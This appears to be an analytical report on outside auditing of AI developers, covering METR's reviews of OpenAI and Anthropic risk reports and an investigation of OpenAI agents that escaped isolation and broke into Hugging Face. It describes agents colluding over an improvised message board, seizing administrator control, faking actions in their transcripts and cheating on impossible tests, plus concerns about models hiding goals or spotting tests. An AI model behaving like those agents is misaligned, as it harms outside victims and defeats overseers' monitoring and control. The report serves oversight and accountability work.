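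Investors have begun to fund commercial testing of AI models. Inc. Russia reports that Vals, a company founded in 2024, raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its staff grew from eight to 25 in under a year, and it plans to hire another 10 to 15. Vals keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers. The developers pay for the tests, which co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to students paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam. That comparison understates how much Vals may depend on its customers, because a handful of AI developers could provide much of its income, while millions of students take the SAT and no single student has much effect on the examiner's income.

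Consultancies have far more staff, and Accenture has already agreed to place evaluators at Anthropic. But it is unclear whether consultancies employ people who can find out why an agent escaped its test environment.

#### Moving between the laboratories and the evaluators

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, which is presumably part of why METR knows what to ask for. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works in a centre that also hosts some laboratory staff.

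Moves from auditors to AI companies worry people more than moves in the other direction, because a reviewer who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. The pay is tempting. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that the median American professor of philosophy, politics or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic nearly three times as much. He compares such departures to the revolving door between regulators and industry, but his examples are economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser, none of them an auditor. No one seems to have published a count of the evaluators who leave for AI companies, or a record of how they rated those companies beforehand. Evaluators could easily produce the count by listing where their former staff went.

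Unlike most scarce workers, evaluators can't set their own terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can choose another or do without. The September accord may change this a little, since six companies have now promised to find an evaluator.

### Standards for the auditors themselves

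In 2022 an internal audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that there were "literally no standards" for AI audits. There are some now. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, a newspaper column by a data scientist who sits on corporate boards, describes the main ones:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company can obtain a certificate that it conforms.
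- ISO/IEC 42006 (July 2025) sets the competence and rigour required of the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue those certificates.
- ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, distinguishes "reasonable" assurance, comparable to a financial audit, from "limited" assurance, which is closer to a review.

A management certificate would not have settled much about GPT-4o. OpenAI could have had an orderly process for approving updates and still shipped the sycophantic one, because it had no test for sycophancy. ISO/IEC 42006 makes it more likely that auditors know how to check such a process, which is useful but only part of the job. Legara also concedes that accountants' knowledge of machine learning and bias is uneven and that methods specific to AI are still maturing.

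AEF-1 is closer to the work of frontier model evaluators, since its questions cover working conditions and conflicts of interest. But an evaluator could answer them all honestly and still be bad at interviewing engineers. The trial of food inspectors that Raji and colleagues cite suggests that evaluators from different organisations could improve by training together, working separately through the same past incident, and comparing their findings.

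## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports and test methods

The closest AI equivalent to the NTSB's record of recommendations and replies is a small set of reviews by METR. In each review, METR read a company's own account of its tests or of a model's risks, asked questions and recommended changes. The companies invited the reviews and were free to ignore the recommendations.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

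Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can train it further for harmful purposes. In 2025, while preparing to release such a model, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to do this itself first. It fine-tuned the model on biology and hacking and checked whether it reached "High", a danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method rather than repeat the experiment. The company explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run such tests. According to METR (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, with preliminary results from another model, o4-mini. They also received a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of o4-mini's tests,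 and then met the researchers.

OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. Their advice had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of these rules had also allowed advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The rules excluded most advice that would have been hard to carry out, so a high adoption rate would not have been very impressive.

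METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and three of the other 11, for a total of eight. OpenAI counts nine, probably because it includes the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considers only partly addressed.

That recommendation concerned how OpenAI decides that a model is "High". An earlier model, o3, was close to the threshold. It beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. A model's ProtocolQA score could decide how OpenAI classified it, so METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria and justify the test's role. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds"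 for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

Publishing the thresholds would take hardly any staff time, but it would let outsiders say that OpenAI had broken its own rule. The simple model of adoption used earlier should probably include that loss of freedom as a factor that makes adoption less likely.

In an appendix to the model's documentation, OpenAI lists ten recommendations that it adopted and three that it declined, without naming the reviewers who made them. It gives its reasons for each refusal:

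- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to take the best of several attempts in every test. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- OpenAI also declined to work out how far the open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse a request. It said that closed models had mostly not refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

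The appendix covers every outside reviewer but has only 13 entries, while METR alone submitted 17 recommendations. By OpenAI's count, it did not adopt eight of METR's recommendations, so at least five refusals have no published reason unless some entries cover several recommendations. METR received the reasons privately, but it describes only the six urgent recommendations in its own summary.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI says it checks such publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI did ask for one cut, a comparison between an early draft of its paper and the published version, which METR had included to show how the company had responded to the request for criteria. OpenAI considers early drafts confidential, but the cut removed evidence of what had happened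 to a recommendation. A contract could avoid this by letting reviewers describe any change the company made, or failed to make, in response to their advice.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

The gpt-oss review took place before release, but Anthropic has asked METR to examine its reasoning about models already in use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. They judged the risk very low but not negligible.

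METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that ran from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report and a draft review by another Anthropic team. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

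One item on the checklist led Anthropic to correct itself. Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards or punishes this reasoning, the model may learn to make it look harmless. Anthropic first replied that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Microsoft also corrected its account of a hack after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board, but Anthropic made its correction before publishing.

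METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved at least three significant issues and eight minor ones, though METR did not say which. One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model behaved well.

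METR also considered whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether each redaction balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text mattered to METR's own disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted evidence about how the models differed.

#### The 2026 review

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the revision too. METR (2026) published both reviews in March and told readers to rely on the review of the original version. Comparing the two shows that METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revision.

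METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. It also pointed to misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's own tasks. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that would not have been available before release.

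During the correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR then worried slightly less about that result but slightly more about errors in the report's other experiments. Penalty-free review is supposed to encourage this kind of candour, though in this case the disclosure slightly reduced Anthropic's credibility.

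Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR said this was because the arrangement was a pilot, and that it wanted future publication checks to cover only redactions. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Even an unused veto does damage, because the public can't know about a review that a company has blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR disclose from the start that the review was under way.

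### A survey of 16 employees

METR next reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The section covers the risk that Claude could automate research, especially AI research, and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic called this risk very low for Opus 4.6. Because its tests had become too easy for its models, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

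METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey proved little. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have chosen the same answer. One heading also hinted at the expected result by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with each. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

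The sample was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because its own tests supported Anthropic's conclusion, as did months of public use without credible reports of Claude automating a field. It recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers and neutral wording, and measures that give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research. It also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, since Claude could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

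This review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. METR noted that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. METR also did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked expertise in that field. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, has done a pilot review for Anthropic.

### What became of the advice

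METR's March and May 2026 reviews do not give the status of its October 2025 recommendations, so this account is based on comparing the texts. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to find ways to set an upper limit on what its models could do on long tasks, to predict their performance in advance, and to test whether they knew when they were being tested. In March 2026 it found little progress on any of these. Anthropic seems to have gone backwards on one point. Its 2025 report stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, but its 2026 report did not. METR wrote that the 2026 report should include this statement, but the revised version still left it out.

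Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before, and its best task-based tests were too easy for its models. This suggests Anthropic still lacked the upper limits METR had asked for in 2025.

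In the August report, Anthropic also judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is relevant to METR's objection about partial automation, though Anthropic had already been monitoring for acceleration in February. A section of thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot", which suggests that Anthropic had not avoided the training practice METR warned about in 2025.

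The table lists the recommendations whose fate can be traced, including criticisms that amounted to a request for a specific change.

| Review | Recommendation | What happened | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Adopted; OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version | METR, OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Fine-tune on data closer to ProtocolQA | Adopted | METR, OpenAI |
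| gpt-oss, 2025 | Plot how biology and hacking scores rise with more attempts | Adopted; OpenAI says in both fields, METR found plots for one test | METR, OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | State what money, skill and data a low-resource attacker is assumed to have | Adopted | METR, OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Separate the model's refusals from its failures | Adopted | METR, OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Give clear criteria for "High" | OpenAI lists it as adopted, METR as partly addressed | METR, OpenAI |
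| gpt-oss, reviewer not named | Four other changes to tests, expert baselines and set-up | Adopted | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, reviewer not named | Take the best of several attempts in every test | Declined | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, reviewer not named | Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds | Declined | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, reviewer not named | Work out how far the open model fills in for closed models' refusals | Declined | OpenAI |
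| Sabotage, 2025 | Summarise redacted evidence on how the models differ | Adopted before publication | METR |
| Sabotage, 2025 | Avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning | Anthropic suggested steps; apparently still a problem in August 2026 | METR, thezvi |
| Sabotage, 2025 | Set upper limits on ability at long tasks | Evidence still very limited in March 2026 | METR |
| Sabotage, 2025 | Predict performance in advance | Few testable predictions in March 2026 | METR |
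| Sabotage, 2025 | Test whether the model can tell a test from real use | No in-depth analysis in March 2026 | METR |
| Sabotage, 2026 | Consider misalignment that arises outside reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR dropped the issue after Anthropic's revision | METR |
| Sabotage, 2026 | Say which abilities sabotage would require | METR dropped the issue after Anthropic's revision | METR |
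| Sabotage, 2026 | State that the conclusion assumes no other major developer uses Claude at scale | Missing from the revision | METR |
| Sabotage, 2026 | Attack the monitoring systems to find weaknesses | A METR employee did this for some systems, under a separate arrangement | METR |
| Automated research, 2026 | Disclose that one survey respondent never directly answered | METR expected the change | METR |
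| Automated research, 2026 | Describe the assumed tool improvements as "modest" | METR expected the change | METR |
| Automated research, 2026 | Consider faster research short of full automation | Anthropic estimated the speed-up in August 2026 | Benzinga |

OpenAI and its reviewers both reported what happened to the recommendations, which revealed their disagreement over the criteria. For Anthropic, most of the reported outcomes come from METR alone. In its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR listed 21 formal recommendations to Anthropic, and the table can show outcomes for only five. For example, nobody seems to have recorded whether Anthropic filtered discussions of scheming out of its training data, kept a set of tests that its developers may not train against, or used several different models to check its training tasks.

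The three "adopted" or "dropped" outcomes for the sabotage reports concern what Anthropic wrote. The requests METR was still making in March were for new tests, and designing a test that a strong model can't pass is much harder than adding a paragraph on reinforcement learning. Anthropic had less than four months between the first review and the second report, so the table can't show how much of the missing work reflects refusal rather than lack of time. It also can't show that METR caused the improvements.

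METR could fill many of these gaps by opening each review with the status of its previous recommendations. It had the chance to do so in its 20 October and 5 November reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic could help by publishing a reply to each recommendation, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss.

### One report on four companies

A review of a company's own risk report starts from the questions the company chose to write about. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a different plan, in which METR would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

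For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

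METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more editorial control than it had over its reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic.

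The companies could still limit what the public learned by redacting or anonymising their own information. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that some interesting supporting details were left out without any note in the text.

A company could also leave without outsiders knowing, at any point before it approved the release of some of its information, so it could have read its private report before deciding. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, readers would have seen only the four remaining names and not known that anyone had left. New York's employers created a similar bias when they commissioned audits of hiring tools and then decided whether to publish them.

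METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions for the same reason. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. Any careful auditor might have left out such claims, so the redactions are probably the larger concern.

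It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for them to take part, but it removes much of the pressure a public report could put on any one of them. METR could still tell each company privately how it compares with the others, as INPO does with nuclear plants. In the medical trials, comparison with top performers worked better than comparison with the average.

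The report's executive summary recommends periodic outside assessment across the industry and clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. It makes no public recommendation to a particular company, so outsiders will have no company-specific advice to check in the next round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026. METR could publish the number of companies that start that round. There are so few candidates that readers might guess which had left, and a company that knew this would have to consider it before leaving.

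## An outside investigation of one incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

METR's reviews of risk reports began with a document the company had written, while the attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders an event to examine. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

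### What the investigators could ask

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of an outside investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for internal work or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
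3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had already proposed versions of the first six questions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, the only one about causes. It was a fair question with a useful answer, because many tasks in the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, were impossible as set, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. But the investigators could not ask how OpenAI's training had produced agents that respond to impossible tasks this way.

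OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the unauthorised messages that agents had been leaving each other during training since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

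The most serious gap is that the investigators had no remit to ask why staff had thought it reasonable to continue. By OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, so they shut the service down and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The decisions to let the run continue and to resume testing both fall within the dates in scope, but the seven questions are about agents.

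OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the company's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its employees.

### Six days in three visits

The original plan gave the investigators two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had improvised. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August.

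The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they needed a way to tell how much they were missing. During the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search found the agents for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search whose terms they knew. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set, which is consistent with true coverage of about 95% or more.

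Other auditors could use this test wherever a company gives them a selection of its records and a second record exists to check it against. But a sample from the message board can't reveal agents that never used it. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal service, and METR's scans suggested that agents sent few messages by other routes.

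The extra visits, beyond the planned two days, changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had faked some of the actions recorded in their own transcripts, apparently as small tests. They also discovered that a name they thought referred to a phase of the agents' project belonged to one of the agents. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Cotra said that the investigators' view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

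OpenAI let the investigators interview nine researchers in some depth, but did not let them run the internal research prototype behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way, or worse, in other conditions.

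As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a basic audit to cost. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) a minute.

The end date also affected the evidence within the scope. By 19 July, agents had gained control of the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in a way that matters, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check this against.

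### Models reading models

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages were hard to understand out of context, so they often had to defer to the agents' analysis.

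METR lists several errors that it caught late. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it described, and Wijk, quoted in The Indian Express, called it "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, but the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

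METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

Using a model from another developer might reduce the risk of shared habits or collusion, though OpenAI would probably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor. A model with public weights, run on OpenAI's own machines, would avoid that objection. Investigators could also hide known cases in the material and count how many the analysis misses. METR happened to have one known case, the faking by the agent that had started the message board, and its automated search missed it. The search found 96 transcripts with clearly faked actions, about 7% of the total, so the true share is probably higher.

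METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, and that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Both claims are probably right. METR could be more confident if people had more time to check the work, but only OpenAI could grant that time.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. Nearly everything they had learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed nearly all of the report's substance.

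The investigators had some protection against OpenAI suppressing their findings. They could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they marked many of the cuts in the text. OpenAI had also announced in advance that it planned to work with METR, so outsiders would have noticed if no report appeared. METR's earlier report on four companies lacked this protection, because a company could leave that project silently.

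OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. It allowed only 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Its other comments led to changes in "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

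OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own technical report, but METR did not see that report before the two organizations published on 26 August. Checking the report's claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

### OpenAI's plan of action

None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI should change, so there would have been no outside recommendations to track. OpenAI wrote its own, and says that CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, helped validate key findings and identify improvements, but the published plan does not separate CrowdStrike's suggestions from OpenAI's. OpenAI names its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board as reviewers of the repairs.

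The table lists some of the promises and their status in August, as OpenAI described it. The last column suggests evidence that would let an outsider confirm that each promise had been kept.

| Promise | Status in August 2026 | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep high-risk tests off the internet | Controls in place, by OpenAI's account; wider restrictions under way | Outsiders try to get a connection out of a random sample of tests |
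| Monitor models' written reasoning | Running in frontier training, evaluations and internal coding; the goal is all work in which a model uses tools | The share of such work covered on a stated date |
| Alert staff within 30 minutes, and pause if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 more | Alerts connected; the first 30 minutes are a goal | Timed logs, including test alerts that staff did not expect |
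| Stop evaluations quickly across the company | Tool in development | An unannounced drill |
| Define which behaviour triggers escalation, and who can halt a run | In development | The written rules and a record of their use |
| Set thresholds for intervening in training | Listed as work under way | The thresholds, and what staff did when a run crossed one |

OpenAI lists several of these under "Changes made", including the tool for stopping evaluations, which it was still developing. An outside editor would probably have asked it to separate finished work from planned work.

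OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders could test this by running the stored transcripts through the monitor. But OpenAI revised the monitor after studying the incident, so passing this test would be weak evidence that the monitor will catch a different incident.

Later news about the repairs also comes mainly from OpenAI. In early October, The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported the company's statement that it had been applying new technical and operational measures for several months. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case. The number of notifications suggests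 that the seven days METR studied covered only a small part of the problem, though some notifications may concern minor activity.

Outside evaluators may now check some of the August plan. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which could show whether the new monitoring works where it matters most. As ITPro describes the assignments, though, none of the four is assigned to check whether each item in the plan has been done.

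### Compared with an accident investigator

The arrangement differs from a transport accident investigation at almost every step.

| Step | NTSB | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Investigates every civil aviation accident | OpenAI invited METR |
| Holding the evidence | Can take wreckage and recorders, and subpoena records | OpenAI held everything; investigators read it on site and could ask for more |
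| Setting the scope | The board decides | OpenAI chose the dates; both sides agreed on the questions |
| Writing the report | The board votes on the text; companies may submit comments | METR wrote it; OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Recommending changes | The board, to anyone | OpenAI, to itself |
| Following up | The board grades replies in public | OpenAI reports its own progress |
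| Time to final report | About a year for the Washington collision | Four weeks |

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers and explain their equipment, but the board leads the work and keeps them out of its analysis. So the help that OpenAI's staff gave METR is not in itself a reason to distrust the result, but it is a problem that OpenAI also decided how much help to give.

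Some of the sharpest criticism came from close to the investigation. In the article that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the outside investigators had covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also guard intellectual property. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that a company can run thousands of such agents with no oversight or licence.

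OpenAI's report also left out a smaller detail, the exact prompt that its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR described the instructions only in general terms.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also called the exercise an "excellent precedent". The access METR received supports this view. When METR tested GPT-4, it never had the version that OpenAI released. This time it received over a thousand unredacted transcripts from an unreleased model, including the agents' raw reasoning, while OpenAI's own investigation was still going on. OpenAI also gave METR more than it had first promised. In early August METR had offered to publish with the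 incomplete data if it could describe their limits, and OpenAI at first chose that option. OpenAI assembled the fuller dataset only after METR's second draft warned that most of the relevant activity might be missing.

That sequence shows that voluntary investigators can put pressure on a company by measuring the gap in their own evidence and saying they will publish the measurement. But the pressure worked because OpenAI cared how the report would read. A company that cared less could have stopped after two days, and METR could have done little except report that it had.

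### Finding out why

Before the terms were settled, METR published a more ambitious proposal. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, AI companies would log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

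Such an investigation would first establish what happened, much as the seven questions did, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to get basic facts out sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these, and it left out the questions about wider patterns, worse behaviour, training and remedies.

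OpenAI has answered part of the training question itself. In a retrospective review, it found that models had sometimes received a reward in training after using its infrastructure in ways it had not intended. This behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also reports that, during a run that contributed to that model, agents shared unauthorised information of a more serious kind increasingly often. These findings are plausible, and easier to believe because they are unflattering, but OpenAI chose what to examine and did the counting itself.

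Outsiders could check OpenAI's findings with the access that METR's proposal lists. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Repeating a full training run would be very expensive, so these tests would probably use smaller models or restart from a version saved partway through training. The classifier count is cheaper and should come first. An outside team that found the same increases in the training data OpenAI examined, and then looked at runs OpenAI had not selected, would have a reasonable basis for judging whether changing the training is the right fix.

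METR's earlier report on four companies documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions. If investigating each one took three people four weeks and $400,000 of computing, the total would be about ten years of one person's work and $17.6 million. Most of the incidents were much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but someone would still have to choose which to investigate. METR's proposal leaves the logging to the companies, which gives them a large influence over that choice. Investigators could guard against this by checking a few of the incidents a company had ranked as minor, chosen at random as Brazil's federal auditors do with municipal projects, to see whether the ranking was fair.

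## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR had to negotiate for access to OpenAI, and it received the fuller set of transcripts only on its third visit. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months, would already be on site with system access when something went wrong. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers think that resident observers could have prevented the break-in. That seems optimistic, because OpenAI's own staff saw an alert two weeks beforehand and let the testing continue. An outsider could not have overruled them, but one on site could have asked why they let it continue.

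In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

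### The dispute over publication

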